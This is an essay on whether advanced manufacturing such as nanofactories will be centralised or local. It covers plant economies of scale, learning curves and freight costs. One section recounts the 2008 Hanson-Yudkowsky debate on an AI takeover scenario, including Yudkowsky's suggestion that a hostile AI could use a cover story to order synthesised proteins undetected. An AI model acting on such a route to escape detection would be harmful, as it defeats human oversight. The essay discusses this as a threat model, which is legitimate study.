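# Will Advanced Manufacturing Be Centralised or Decentralised, and Who Will Control It?

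## What is being asked, and where did the debate start?

Manufacturing can be centralised, with a few large plants shipping goods to users, or decentralised (local), with goods made in many small plants near users or even in their homes. Over the last few centuries, it has moved towards specialised producers who trade with one another over long distances. Some writers expect newer techniques to reverse this trend, including 3D printing, which builds objects layer by layer from a digital design, and nanotechnology, the attempt to control matter at the scale of atoms.

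Decentralising manufacturing would affect control as well as prices. When only a few plants make a powerful piece of equipment, the people who run or regulate those plants can refuse to supply it, and someone may notice an unusual order. A household that can make the same equipment from a downloaded file needs no one's permission and may go unnoticed. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, as part of a much longer dispute about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published that dispute as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

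### Five meanings of "centralised"

People use "centralised" and "decentralised" to describe at least five different things. The first is plant size, or how much of the total supply comes from a single site. The second is the distance between the plant and the user. The third is ownership, which is separate from size because one firm can own a thousand small plants and rival firms can each run one enormous one. The fourth is control of the designs, meaning who decides what the plants may make and who may alter the designs. The fifth is the supply of inputs, or how many firms can provide the materials, parts and machines that plants need to run.

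Coca-Cola production is decentralised in some of these senses and centralised in others. Water is heavy and available almost everywhere, so bottlers fill the bottles in a great many plants, usually in the country where people will drink them. That makes production fairly decentralised by distance, but less so by plant size, because a modern bottling line fills tens of thousands of bottles an hour. Many separate companies own the bottling plants, but one company holds the recipe and the trademark, and it makes the concentrate in far fewer places. A bottler that fell out with that company would still have its building, machines and water but could no longer make the product, so the number of bottling plants is a poor guide to who controls the industry.

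The 2008 debate also uses "local" in two senses that are easy to confuse. A "local" factory is near the user, while a "local" burst of technological growth is confined to a single group or project as the rest of the world stands still. Hanson and Yudkowsky cared about factories largely because of their bearing on this kind of growth.

### The nanofactory and the quarrel of 1996

The debate centres on the nanofactory, a hypothetical appliance that would build products with atomic precision from simple feedstocks. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) recounts that Drexler's *Engines of Creation* first described tiny self-reproducing factories that would roam the landscape like bacteria and live off whatever they found there. Drexler later favoured a general-purpose factory about the size of a refrigerator. It would make any ordinary consumer item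 from a design and a few standard chemicals, much as a general-purpose computer runs any software.

In September 1996, a group of futurists argued on an internet mailing list about whether anyone would still need factories if such an appliance worked well. One of them, Lyle Burkhead, had predicted that factories would still have elaborate buildings, expensive equipment and investors to repay. Hanson thought this was the simplest expectation and that anyone who disagreed had the burden of proof. Dan Clemmensen (1996) accepted that burden in *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*. He argued that nanotechnology would very likely make it cheaper to produce almost anything locally than merely to transport it from a central site. He thought people could then leave the global economy and live lavishly on free designs, cheap matter and sunlight. He expected the energy, goods transport, construction,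 manufacturing and farming industries to disappear, along with most of banking.

The reply that Hanson (1996) posted under the same title a few hours later began: "This statement is not self-evident. Defend it."

Let H be the cost of making an item at home, C the cost of making it in a central plant, and T the cost of shipping it. Home production is cheaper when H is less than C + T. Clemmensen first claimed that H is less than T alone, which would make home production cheaper even if central plants gave their goods away. Defending this the same evening, he claimed only that T would exceed the difference between H and C. That restates the condition for home production to be cheaper, so he still needed reasons to expect the condition to hold. He gave two. A universal assembler retools itself as it goes, building tools to build tools, so a one-off item should cost little more than a mass-produced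 one. Transport also needs infrastructure that somebody must build and maintain. The first reason is a real argument that H and C would converge. But Clemmensen admitted he had only a "gut feeling" that shipping would cost more than the remaining gap, and added that without a working example Hanson had nothing better than an opinion either.

Hanson replied the next day, objecting to how people were arguing rather than claiming the opposite. He wanted them to state their uncertainties at the start, and saw too many flat assertions about what would happen with nanotechnology. He also doubted that cheap production could upend the economy by itself. By his recollection, production, including the labour to run it, accounted for only about 15% of US GDP, and firms also pay to invent products, market them and retool for them. That figure limits how much anyone could save by making production cheaper,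 but it doesn't show where production would take place.

A week later Hanson (1996), in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, set out what the self-sufficient household would require. There would have to be a device that can turn its surroundings into feedstock, retool itself, build things with few errors, and repair or replace itself. Suppose it is smaller than a house and can copy itself within a year from the stuff on an acre of land. Even so, a string of further conditions has to hold:

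- most people own an acre, and can defend their title to it without heavy taxes or fees;
- nobody strictly enforces copyright on the device's design;
- free public designs are not much worse than private ones;
- a general-purpose device at home is nearly as efficient as distant specialised ones, after counting shipping;
- people would rather live among their gadgets than in a dense city.

Hanson accepted that someone could eventually build the device, but doubted that all the conditions would be met. Clemmensen agreed that all of them, and others, had to hold. He also thought this unlikely, but his reason was that he expected superintelligence to arrive first and change everything. He added that the belief that today's economy would absorb nanotechnology without a revolution also rested on many assumptions, which he considered at least as shaky.

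Burkhead had meanwhile tried to prove that household self-sufficiency could not last. *Re: SCI and ECON Nanotech* (Clemmensen, 1996) quotes his argument. Real machines use energy, take time, cost something to reprogram and demand some skill, so some products will take more effort than others, and any such difference gives people a reason to specialise and trade. Clemmensen noticed that this leaves out shipping costs. Trade in goods pays only if shipping costs less than the difference between the buyer's manufacturing cost and the seller's, which is the 1996 inequality again. He conceded that people would go on trading designs and knowledge, even if many designers gave their work away. By the end of the month, Clemmensen, the most committed advocate of home production, was describing a world with local plants and a wide exchange of designs.

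Hanson came back to the subject in 2003, when he was preparing for a workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology. He was by then unsure how many people still took the home-factory vision seriously. His abstract for the workshop, which Hanson (2003) posted as *Social Implications of Nanotech*, broke the vision into five assumptions:

- manufacturers can place atoms where they want them;
- general-purpose plants displace most specialised ones;
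- small general-purpose plants in or near homes dominate manufacturing;
- those plants are so cheap and fast that they usually stand idle, as PCs do;
- a plant can copy itself within a year.

Each can fail even if those before it hold. For example, a general-purpose plant could serve a whole region. Hanson thought such a plant could move into the home only if its production process ran almost without human help.

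### The posts of November and December 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about AI on the blog in June 2008. The main series of posts began on 12 November, when Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that improves its own tools in secret until it can expand suddenly and dominate most industries. On 13 and 15 November he compared UberTool with computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team, which had brilliant tools but did not take over any industry. On 16 November he listed the conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky answered with posts on the history of life and of intelligence, and Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts.

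Manufacturing became prominent in the debate on 27 November. Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination" was about factories that contain their own supply chain, and Hanson replied the same day with extracts from "Dreams of Autarky", his essay against expecting self-sufficiency. Over the next three days they argued about whether such technologies lead to total war or to a single world power. "Whither Manufacturing?" appeared on 2 December, the same day as Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff", and his "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" followed on 3 December. Hanson began to close his side of the debate on 7 December. Neither had persuaded the other, and the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists another debate, held live in June 2011, and further posts in 2014 and 2017.

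The underlying dispute was about an AI that can rewrite its own program. Each improvement might make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the process fizzles out if each improvement leads on average to less than one more, and runs away if it leads to more than one. He thought a single AI could run away like this, which the debaters called "foom", and become strong enough to take over the world. Hanson summarised the view on 30 November as an AI going from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, and he found that speed the hardest part to accept. In his experience, tools improve through thousands of small insights from a large community, so one project should not be able to leave everyone else behind.

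Manufacturing matters to the takeover scenario because an AI, however clever, needs physical equipment to overpower anyone. If it must buy that equipment from a worldwide network of plants, it depends on other people, who may notice what it is doing. An AI that controlled a nanofactory would avoid both problems, and could also improve its own hardware without waiting for suppliers. For this reason, Hanson wrote on 7 December that the scenario worried him less if manufacturing is less local.

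### "Whither Manufacturing?"

Hanson's short post of 2 December challenged the tendency to picture "full-scale nanotechnology" as a fridge-sized appliance that makes anything from a few cartridges. He suspected that people had generalised too much from the personal computer, and wrote that there is "no general law of increasingly local production". Where production takes place depends on economies of scale, meaning a fall in cost per unit as a plant produces more, and on the diseconomies that work against them.

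| Factor | Pushes towards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | Centralised | Big plants can often make things more cheaply, especially near key inputs |
| Bulk processing | Centralised | By the two-thirds law, equipment cost grows more slowly than throughput |
| Transport | Local | Shipping from a few big plants costs more |
| Speed of delivery | Local | Nearby plants deliver sooner |
| Variety of products | Local | Local plants can offer a wider range |
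| Variety of methods | Local | Many plants can try many ways of working |
| Innovation and adaptation | Either | Depends on other details |
| Fear of relying on foreigners | Local | Governments want supply at home |
| Fear of secession | Centralised | A region that cannot supply itself finds it harder to leave |
| Regulation | Local | Small plants avoid it more easily |
| Subsidies | Centralised | Large plants win more of them |
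| Weak intellectual property | Centralised | Producers sell parts and keep the recipes |
| Tacit knowledge | Centralised | Producers often do not know how they achieve their quality |
| Skilled labour | Centralised | Firms would like to automate it away and do not know how |

Hanson stated the facts in the last three rows of the table but not their directions. The directions shown are the natural reading, since a firm that cannot write down or protect its know-how has little to send to a machine in someone's home.

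Hanson gave the factors no weights, and the table adds none. One large factor can outweigh a dozen small ones, so counting the rows on each side doesn't give a forecast. Hanson concluded that the best degree of locality will depend on how all the factors change over the coming decades. He warned against confident predictions from only one or two of them, which also applies to predictions based only on the low cost of big plants. He referred readers to his paper *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* for a fuller treatment.

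The factors also affect different kinds of centralisation. Subsidies affect the size of plants, and weak intellectual property protection affects who holds the designs. A government that fears foreign suppliers may get an assembly plant in every province and still import the critical component.

Yudkowsky did not object to most of the post. In the comments he suggested "nanoblocks", small units that rearrange themselves on demand into whatever the owner needs, and thought they would make production more local and design more global. Clemmensen had reached much the same split in 1996. Hanson then connected the question to AI, arguing that a hostile AI would find it harder to build what it needs undetected if manufacturing were less local.

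Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently clever AI could invent a cover story. He pointed out that most laboratories already had their proteins synthesised elsewhere, and that an AI could place such an order without setting off any alarm. His example shows that production can be concentrated without being scrutinised. Synthesis had gathered in specialist suppliers, but they took orders from strangers. Having few plants helps only if someone there checks the orders and can recognise a dangerous one. Hanson replied that conquering the world might take more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky countered that ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins, are fairly general molecular factories. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence the scenario now required, since a week-old machine would have to turn a few proteins into a small industry more powerful than the rest of the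 world's.

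## Why do big plants often make things more cheaply?

The two-thirds law is probably the best-known reason to expect large plants. Hanson, who includes it as one factor in "Whither Manufacturing?", reasoned that a machine's throughput grows with its volume, while the cost of making and managing it tends to grow with its surface area. The law predicts costs fairly well, but this usual explanation is partly wrong.

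### The two-thirds law

A cubic steel tank with sides one metre long holds one cubic metre and needs six square metres of plate. A tank with sides two metres long holds eight cubic metres and needs 24 square metres of plate. If the plate is equally thick in both tanks and accounts for most of the cost, the larger tank costs about four times as much. If material also spends the same time in each tank, the larger one processes eight times as much, so the equipment cost per unit processed falls by about half.

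The same arithmetic works for any shape. Multiplying every length by λ multiplies the area by λ² and the volume by λ³, so area grows as the two-thirds power of volume, as AIChE's *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering* explains. Engineers estimate the cost of a new plant from a known one with a more general formula:

cost = reference cost × (capacity ÷ reference capacity)^α

In the tank example, the exponent α is two-thirds. An exponent of 1 would mean no economies of scale, and lower exponents mean larger savings.

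Measured exponents vary a good deal. Dahlgren (2014), in *Rescaling Capital*, a dissertation on the size of industrial equipment, gives a typical range of 0.6 to 0.8. For whole chemical plants, Seoul National University's *Estimation of Capital Costs* gives 0.5 to 0.85, with an average of 0.6, and warns that the resulting estimates are accurate only to within 25–50%. Individual machines differ too. Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* lists 0.5 for industrial boilers, 0.68 for blowers and fans, and 0.73 for columns with trays, and works out an exponent of 0.64 for an example plant. These differences matter when a plant grows eightfold:

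| Exponent | Cost of eight times the capacity | Cost per unit of capacity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 35% of the original | Industrial boilers |
| 0.6 | 3.5 times | 44% | Average chemical plant |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 50% | The steel tank |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 66% | Top of Dahlgren's typical range |
| 0.9 | 6.5 times | 81% | Some gas-compression plants with many machines |
| 1 | 8 times | 100% | No economies of scale |

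Plants full of machinery save less from size, presumably because they often expand by adding machines instead of enlarging a vessel.

*Right-Sizing Reactors* (Lovering, 2025) describes a 1983 survey of 28 studies of nuclear plants that found scaling exponents from 0.25 to 1, with a mean of 0.6. Engineers still use that mean, but the evidence for it is thin. All 28 studies drew on the same American reactors, completed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and much of the spread came from the researchers' choice of statistical model.

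### Why the usual explanation fails

Dahlgren shows that a bigger tank often needs thicker walls, contrary to what the tank example assumes. In a spherical pressure vessel, the stress in the wall is proportional to the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. Doubling the radius at the same pressure therefore requires a wall twice as thick. With four times the area and twice the thickness, the larger vessel needs eight times the steel to hold eight times the volume, so it uses just as much steel per unit of volume. A larger structure also has to carry more of its own weight, which is why an elephant's bones are disproportionately thicker than a mouse's.

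Yet large equipment tends to cost less per unit of capacity. Dahlgren attributes much of this to costs that hardly depend on size, such as planning, design, and control and monitoring equipment. Engineers may also have put more effort into refining large units than small pilot ones. This matters for the future of small plants because manufacturers can reduce these costs, whereas they can't change the geometry of a sphere. They can spread one design over a thousand small units and buy cheaper sensors for them.

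Without such changes, small plants are at a serious disadvantage. *Scaling Relations in Modular Process Design*, a 2019 conference presentation, points out that scaling down works poorly for the same technologies that scale up well. With a scaling exponent of 0.6, a plant a tenth of the size costs about a quarter as much to build, or two and a half times as much per unit of capacity.

### Where bigger stops being cheaper

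Physical limits stop some equipment from growing. Engineers can postpone the problem of weight with lighter and stronger materials, but heat causes trouble as well. A large vessel has less surface for each unit of volume, so a reaction that releases a lot of heat may need heat exchangers inside it. A small reactor might lose enough heat through its walls. (For hot or cold storage, the same geometry favours a large vessel.)

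Breakdowns also cost more when one machine does all the work. Suppose a single large machine works 95% of the time. A hundred small machines with the same reliability, failing independently, would provide at least 90% of full output about 99% of the time. A buyer who needs steady output can therefore keep less spare capacity with small machines. This advantage shrinks if the machines share a design fault or a power supply.

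Demand is often the tighter limit. If equipment cost rises with capacity to the power of two-thirds, a plant with eight times the capacity has half the equipment cost per unit, but only if it runs at full capacity. At half load, its equipment costs as much per unit as a small plant's at full load. Large plants can take years to plan and build, and decades of sales to recover the investment, so their owners have to forecast demand far ahead.

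The minimum efficient scale is the smallest plant size at which unit cost reaches its lowest level. According to the encyclopedia entry *Economies of Scale*, growth beyond this size tends not to change unit production costs over a wide range of sizes. Centralisation depends on how large this scale is relative to the market. If an efficient plant supplies 2% of demand, fifty such plants can operate at the lowest unit cost, but if it supplies 30%, only three can.

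Vernon argues in *Manufacturing and the US Economy* that in most manufacturing, unit costs start to rise before a plant is big enough to supply the world. Cars, petrol, timber and cement tend to have regional producers. Producers of flat-screen televisions, computer chips, ships and phones tend to supply the world, because their unit costs keep falling at larger scales and shipping costs little relative to the product's value.

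### Set-up costs and specialised machines

Some savings come from making many identical items, whatever the size of the plant's vessels. Saylor Academy's *Economies of Scale and Scope* gives the example of a firm that makes a million identical car taillights and buys a $50,000 automated stamping machine, which adds only five cents to the cost of each light. For a firm making 10,000, the machine would add five dollars to each, so the smaller firm would probably choose a slower, more general machine and accept higher labour costs.

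Moulds and dies work the same way. Vernon writes that they can take months to make and must produce hundreds of thousands of parts to break even. For small orders, most of the expense can be office work: quoting, programming the machine, scheduling the job and invoicing. In an ordinary low-volume shop, the steel in a steel part may make up only a few per cent of its cost.

Software can remove much of the work of pricing, preparing and scheduling each order. At SendCutSend, an American company that makes custom metal parts, a customer uploads a design and gets an immediate price. Software then prepares the machine instructions and schedules the job. The company has about 350 employees and more than $100 million in annual sales. Vernon expects this model to make small production runs much cheaper, but also to consolidate the industry into far fewer and larger firms.

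New machinery has removed a reason for large factories before. A big steam engine used fuel more efficiently than several small ones, so factory owners gathered their machines around one engine and drove them with shafts and belts. Electric motors let each machine have its own power source. C4SS's *On “Economies of Scale” and Other Magical Incantations*, an essay advocating small-scale production, argues that this removed much of the need for large factories, and that they survived because of state subsidies and restraints on competition. The point about motors is sound, but it doesn't follow that subsidies explain why large factories survived, because spreading the cost of specialised tooling and set-up over more units still makes each unit cheaper.

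### Learning by making more

Costs also fall as producers gain experience. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright predicted that the labour needed to build the Nth aircraft frame would fall in proportion to N^(−1/3), or about 21% with each doubling of the total number built. A Swedish steel mill at Horndal became 2% more productive each year for 15 years with hardly any new investment. Researchers have credited training and better working conditions and organisation.

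*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual formula for a learning curve:

Y = aX^b, and learning rate = 1 − 2^b

Here Y is the cost per unit, X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. A learning rate of 20% means b is about −0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. After ten doublings, the 1,024th costs about $107. Ten more doublings would cut the cost to about $12, but the producer would have to make over a million units to get there.

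Whether learning centralises production depends on which firms benefit from it. Suppose two firms each made their first unit for $1,000, and one has now made 8,000 units and the other 1,000. If each learns only from its own work, the leader is three doublings ahead and its unit cost is 51% of its rival's, about $55 against $108. It can charge less, win more orders and pull further ahead. If all knowledge spreads immediately, both firms' costs depend on the 9,000 units they have made between them, so the leader's extra output gives it no cost advantage.

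In real industries, some knowledge spreads as workers change employers and competitors take products apart, but unwritten know-how tends to stay where it developed. Some learning is also built into machines. The economist Kenneth Arrow assumed in 1962 that equipment has a fixed productivity once installed, so improvements arrive with newer equipment. To the extent that this is true, a newcomer can buy much of the industry's experience from a machine supplier. Factories could then spread out even as the supplier became more important.

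The leader's advantage can also become less important as a product gets cheaper. If both firms in the example go through another ten doublings, the leader's costs are still 51% of its rival's, but the gap shrinks from about $53 a unit to less than $6. A shipping cost of $10 a unit would then be enough to protect the smaller firm from a distant leader, which it wasn't at first.

A learning curve, which attributes falling costs to production experience, can fit the data well without showing that making more units caused the savings. The engineer Jessika Trancik and collaborators tested six proposed cost "laws" on 62 technologies by using early data to predict later costs. *'Economy of scale laws' hold up well against observed data, study finds* (2013) reports that they found production grows exponentially for a wide range of products. When output grows this way, a curve that attributes falling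 costs to the passage of time can fit equally well.

### Many small units instead of one large one

Hanson's "Whither Manufacturing?" begins by recalling that in the 1970s, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on bigger machines. People bought personal computers anyway, paying more for processing to avoid the administrative overheads of sharing.

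*Small Modular Infrastructure* (2013), by Dahlgren, Caner Göçmen, Klaus Lackner and Garrett van Ryzin, argues that small units might match large ones even on capital cost, because mass production brings faster learning. The evidence is in Dahlgren's dissertation, which compares published learning rates for small technologies, where one unit serves fewer than 100 consumers, and large ones, where one unit serves more than 10,000. The mean was 20.5% across 41 rates for small technologies and 10.8% across 26 rates for large ones. A difference this large would be very unlikely if both groups came from the same distribution.

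Dahlgren then compares two ways to build N times the capacity of a small unit. Let k be the cost of the first small unit and let ε be 1 minus the learning rate:

- one large unit costs k × N^α;
- N small units cost k × N^(1 + log₂ε) ÷ (1 + log₂ε).

At a 20% learning rate, the exponent for small units is 0.68, well within the usual range of α. Dahlgren concludes that building bigger units and building more units save about the same amount, but this compares only the exponents. When the exponents match, the division in the second formula makes the small units about 47% more expensive. When N is 1,000, the large unit costs about 108 times as much as the first small one, and the thousand small units together cost about 160 times as much.

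The small units become competitive on cost when other sites buy them too. A second thousand small units costs about 96, roughly the same as a second large unit if large units have a 10.8% learning rate. For a third site, the small units cost about 81 and the large one about 90. So the case for small units is strongest for a standard product that customers buy repeatedly, and weak for a one-off project.

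Lackner's favourite comparison is between a car engine and a power plant. Both turn fuel into mechanical work, at comparable efficiencies under ideal conditions, but the engine costs about $10 per kilowatt and the plant about $1,000. Mass production surely explains some of this hundredfold gap. But the price per kilowatt overstates the engine's advantage, because a car engine wears out after a few thousand hours and a power plant runs for decades.

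A thousand small machines may cost more to run than a few large ones because they may need far more people to look after them. Dahlgren examined American coal, combined-cycle, gas-turbine and nuclear generators. With one exception, larger generators had slightly lower operating costs, but the advantage disappeared or reversed after he subtracted labour. Cheap automation could therefore remove the main operating advantage of size. Small units also let owners add capacity gradually. They can stand together on one site, as Columbia Business School's *Building Small* notes, so a large plant can use small machines.

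### The evidence from energy

A later, broader study in *Science*, *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020), compared "granular" energy technologies, which are small, cheap and easy to replicate, with "lumpy" ones, which are large and hard to divide. Granular technologies had higher learning rates. Ordinary learning rates also count savings from making each unit bigger, but the relationship remained when the researchers removed those savings. In both versions, unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in learning rates.

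Cheaper units also spread from 1% to 50% of their market faster, though unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in speed. Cars were an exception, spreading slowly because roads and cities had to change around them. In data on 350 electricity projects, the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants, but fell with size for solar and wind farms, which consist of many standard units. Wilson and colleagues saw no granular substitute for long-distance air travel or for making steel and cement.

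Other reviews broadly agree about learning. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes a review of 67 studies in which small generating technologies tended to have higher learning rates. The rates for individual technologies are much less reliable. Nuclear power has a learning rate of 21% in Dahlgren's table but a negative one in Wilson and colleagues' data, and the same switch from positive to negative occurs for equipment that removes sulphur from flue gas. A different choice of countries, years or cost measures can apparently reverse the result for a single technology. The physicist Bart Sweerts and colleagues published another study of unit size and learning in 2020. They caution that technologies at different stages of maturity have very different room for learning, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Think small learn fast might be the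 way to go* (2020).

Nuclear power is the hardest test of the idea that bigger plants are cheaper, because the industry chose large reactors early and often faced higher costs as a result. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in the US state of Georgia were about seven years late and $17 billion over budget. Lovering also cites a study of eight countries in which costs escalated most in those with the largest economies of scale. Greater size seems to bring complexity, regulation and delays that raise costs, even though large reactors may be cheaper if all else is equal.

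In South Korea, however, costs fell as the country repeated a standard large design, and Chinese costs halved over the first twenty years of commercial deployment. Repetition can evidently lower the cost of large units too, if a country builds enough of them at a steady pace.

Small reactors have not yet had the same chance. Lovering says modelling shows that they could become cheaper than large ones within the first dozen units, but this depends on manufacturers getting enough orders to justify their factories. Her publisher, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, promotes nuclear power, so her forecast deserves less weight than the construction record. Other modelling found that a single small reactor was the least vulnerable to delays, while a plant with several small reactors in one cooling pool was the most vulnerable because workers still had to build the pool on site. Alva Energy found that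 larger reactors had a higher ratio of off-site to on-site work (*Nuclear Engineering & Design publishes Alva's research on the construction economics*), so making a reactor smaller doesn't necessarily move more of the work into a factory.

### Solar panels: small products from big factories

Solar panels are the clearest success for small units. A household can install a few, and a power company can install millions of the same kind. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* reports that published learning rates for solar modules, meaning the percentage fall in cost each time cumulative production doubles, average 23%, although the highest is about four times the lowest. That range makes long forecasts unreliable. After ten doublings of production, a 10% learning rate leaves 35% of the original cost, while a 40% rate leaves less than 1%.

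Wilson and colleagues report that factories making solar modules increased their output by orders of magnitude, and that this growth explains over a third of the fall in module costs from 2001 to 2012. For coal, the savings came from enlarging the power plants themselves, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

According to the review of 67 studies, small technologies improve quickly for much the same reason, because a central factory can make many similar units and keep refining the process. Making a product smaller can therefore centralise its manufacture further. Chinese factories now make most of the world's solar panels. A household with rooftop panels can generate electricity without anyone's permission, and the panels will keep working for years even if the manufacturer stops supplying them. But the household can't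 make another panel, and a country that wants many more still depends on the factories.

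## What draws production closer to the customer?

A solar panel can be shipped across an ocean and stored for months without losing much of its value, but ready-mixed concrete, the wet kind delivered in trucks with revolving drums, hardens if it waits too long. It is also heavy and cheap, so it is usually made near the customer. Syverson suggests in *Ready-Mixed Concrete* that perhaps only ice is harder to transport among manufactured products. In 2002, American shipments in the category that consists mostly of ready-mixed concrete travelled 32 miles on average, against 546 miles for all goods. The country had 5,570 ready-mixed concrete plants, with an average of 18 employees each. In 2005, the Atlanta area had 123 plants, and even Fargo, North Dakota, had five.

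Concrete production used to be even more local. In 1930 the United States had only a handful of ready-mixed plants, and builders usually mixed concrete on site from bagged cement, as many in developing countries still do. After construction boomed in the 1940s, demand was high enough to keep specialised plants busy, so mixing moved off site, but only as far as a truck could drive before the concrete set.

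Ownership then became more concentrated while the plants stayed local. Between 1958 and 2002 the number of plants rose by half, but the number of firms fell from about 3,100 to under 2,600. A firm with several plants in a city can run all their deliveries from one office, which needs fewer staff and lets one plant cover for another.

### Weight, value and distance

Freight costs depend heavily on weight, so distance matters most for goods that are worth little per ton. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics and U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 Commodity Flow Survey* (2026) gives the value and weight of goods shipped within the United States. Vernon and Stephen Malina, in *The Case for Less Centralized Atoms* (2022), put trucking at 15 to 20 cents per ton-mile. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how far a truck can carry each product before freight adds 10% to its cost. The table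 uses 20 cents per ton-mile and tons of 2,000 pounds.

| Product | Value per ton | Distance at which freight reaches 10% of value |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel and crushed stone | $16 | 8 miles |
| Cement | $120 | 60 miles |
| Petrol | $870 | 440 miles |
| Vehicles and parts | $7,400 | 3,700 miles |
| Electronic, electrical and office equipment | $16,000 | 8,200 miles |
| Medicines | $44,000 | 22,000 miles |

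The real distances are shorter for bulky goods, which fill a truck before they reach its weight limit, and about four times longer by rail, which costs around 5 cents per ton-mile. But products differ so much that the ranking is fairly reliable. Gravel and concrete have local markets. Cement is a dry powder that keeps in a silo, so one cement plant can supply concrete plants across a region. Phones, displays and computer chips have world markets. Stratechery's *A Chance to Build* points out that chip-making is more centred in Taiwan than ever, even though Taiwan has become one of the world's richest places and high wages should in theory have made it less competitive.

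In the 2022 survey, 56% of the tonnage travelled less than 50 miles, but only a third of the value did. Average distances are harder to interpret because they count a parcel and a trainload equally, and small parcels tend to go farther. Shipments under 50 pounds averaged 584 miles, while those between 50,000 and 100,000 pounds averaged 80. The average can therefore mislead for a regional product like cement, whose average shipment went 762 miles, farther than that of electronics.

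An average weighted by tons avoids this problem. In 2002 it was 277 miles for all goods, about half the average per shipment, according to *Average Length of Haul by Major Commodity Group*. The average ton of electronics travelled 612 miles and the average ton of coal 448. Coal is cheap and heavy, but it has to be mined where it is found. Local production therefore needs local inputs as well as local customers.

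### Time, stock and variety

Most cars come from plants in the same part of the world as their buyers, probably in large part because of shipping delays. If a truck can carry a car thousands of miles for a tenth of its value, and a ship can do it for less, freight costs alone wouldn't stop a few plants from supplying everyone. In *Time as a Trade Barrier*, Hummels and Schaur (2013) studied how exporters to the United States choose between fast, expensive air freight and slow, cheap sea freight, and estimated that each day in transit is equivalent to a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1%. If those costs simply add up, twenty days at sea are equivalent to a tariff of 12% to 42%.

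According to Quartz's *Time is money*, vehicles are at the top of this range, at about 2% a day, because they are expensive to store. Even in rich countries, imported goods take 5.5 days on average to clear customs, leave the port and head inland. For a car, that wait costs about as much as 4,000 miles of trucking. Delays cost little for bulk goods such as coal and fertiliser.

Hummels and Schaur found that parts and components were the most time-sensitive goods. This gives suppliers a reason to locate near the factories they serve, which may be far from the final customer. The need for fast delivery can therefore concentrate an industry in one region instead of spreading it out.

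A seller can also deliver sooner by using faster transport. Vernon recalls that every industrial town once had several workshops making parts to order, because customers had to be a short drive away. Trucks and parcel services now let one shop serve a much larger area. Most of the wait for a custom part comes from queues, missing materials or slow quotes. A shop that cuts its queue by two weeks saves its customers more time than it would by moving 500 miles closer to them.

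Local plants could reduce the need to keep finished goods in stock. A contributor to LessWrong's rerun of *Whither Manufacturing?* imagined general-purpose plants that store standard sub-units, assemble them to order and ship the product within hours. For goods that need specialised plants, though, central storage has an advantage. If demand in each of a hundred towns varies independently and by a similar amount, high demand in some towns will partly offset low demand in others, so one central warehouse needs only about a tenth of the reserve stock that a hundred local ones would need in total. A general-purpose plant gets much the same benefit without the central warehouse, because it can turn the same materials into whichever product sells.

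Local plants can offer more variety if their machines switch quickly between products. In mid-century American car plants, changing the dies on a press could take a day or more, so manufacturers left presses making the same part for months. Taiichi Ohno of Toyota had cut the change to three minutes by the late 1950s, as Kevin Carson's *Back to the Future* recounts. Ohno then found that small batches cost less per part than huge ones, because the factory held fewer half-finished parts and workers noticed defects at once. But Toyota was a large company, and quick changeovers let large plants make many products too.

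### How many plants?

The following simple model is only an illustration of how plant costs and freight costs interact. Suppose N identical plants serve an area A, where customers are evenly spread and buy a total quantity Q. By the two-thirds law, a plant that makes Q/N costs k·(Q/N)^(2/3), where k is the general level of plant costs. Together, the N plants cost k·Q^(2/3)·N^(1/3), which rises with N.

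Each plant delivers to an area of A/N, so the average delivery distance is c·(A/N)^(1/2), where c depends on the shape of the area. If t is the cost of carrying one unit for one mile, then:

total cost = k·Q^(2/3)·N^(1/3) + t·c·Q·(A/N)^(1/2)

Adding plants saves money until the next one costs more than it saves in freight. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the cheapest number:

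best N = [1.5·t·c·A^(1/2)·Q^(1/3) ÷ k]^(6/5)

For an industry that starts with 100 plants, the results are:

| Change | Best number of plants | Output of each plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plant costs halve | 230 | 44% of the original |
| Freight costs halve | 44 | 230% |
| Both halve | 100 | Unchanged |
| Demand doubles | 132 | 152% |

Technology makes plants cheaper, which spreads production out, but it also makes freight cheaper, which concentrates it. More advanced manufacturing could therefore be either more or less centralised. Growth in demand leads to both more plants and bigger ones.

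Vernon and Malina, who favour decentralisation, hope for cheap self-driving electric trucks. They report that wages and benefits account for half the cost of trucking, and fuel and maintenance for another 32%. Removing the driver and halving fuel and maintenance would cut the total by about two-thirds. In the model, that would reduce the number of plants from 100 to about 27. Small, flexible trucks could therefore concentrate production in fewer factories, even as they decentralise freight.

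At the best number of plants, freight makes up 40% of total cost, whatever the values of k and t. Karnani (1983), in *The trade‐off between production and transportation costs in determining optimal plant size*, derived a more general version of this result, in which the ratio of transport to production costs depends only on the economies of scale in each. A steady freight share therefore doesn't show that cheaper transport has had little effect, because firms may have spent the savings on shipping goods farther from bigger plants.

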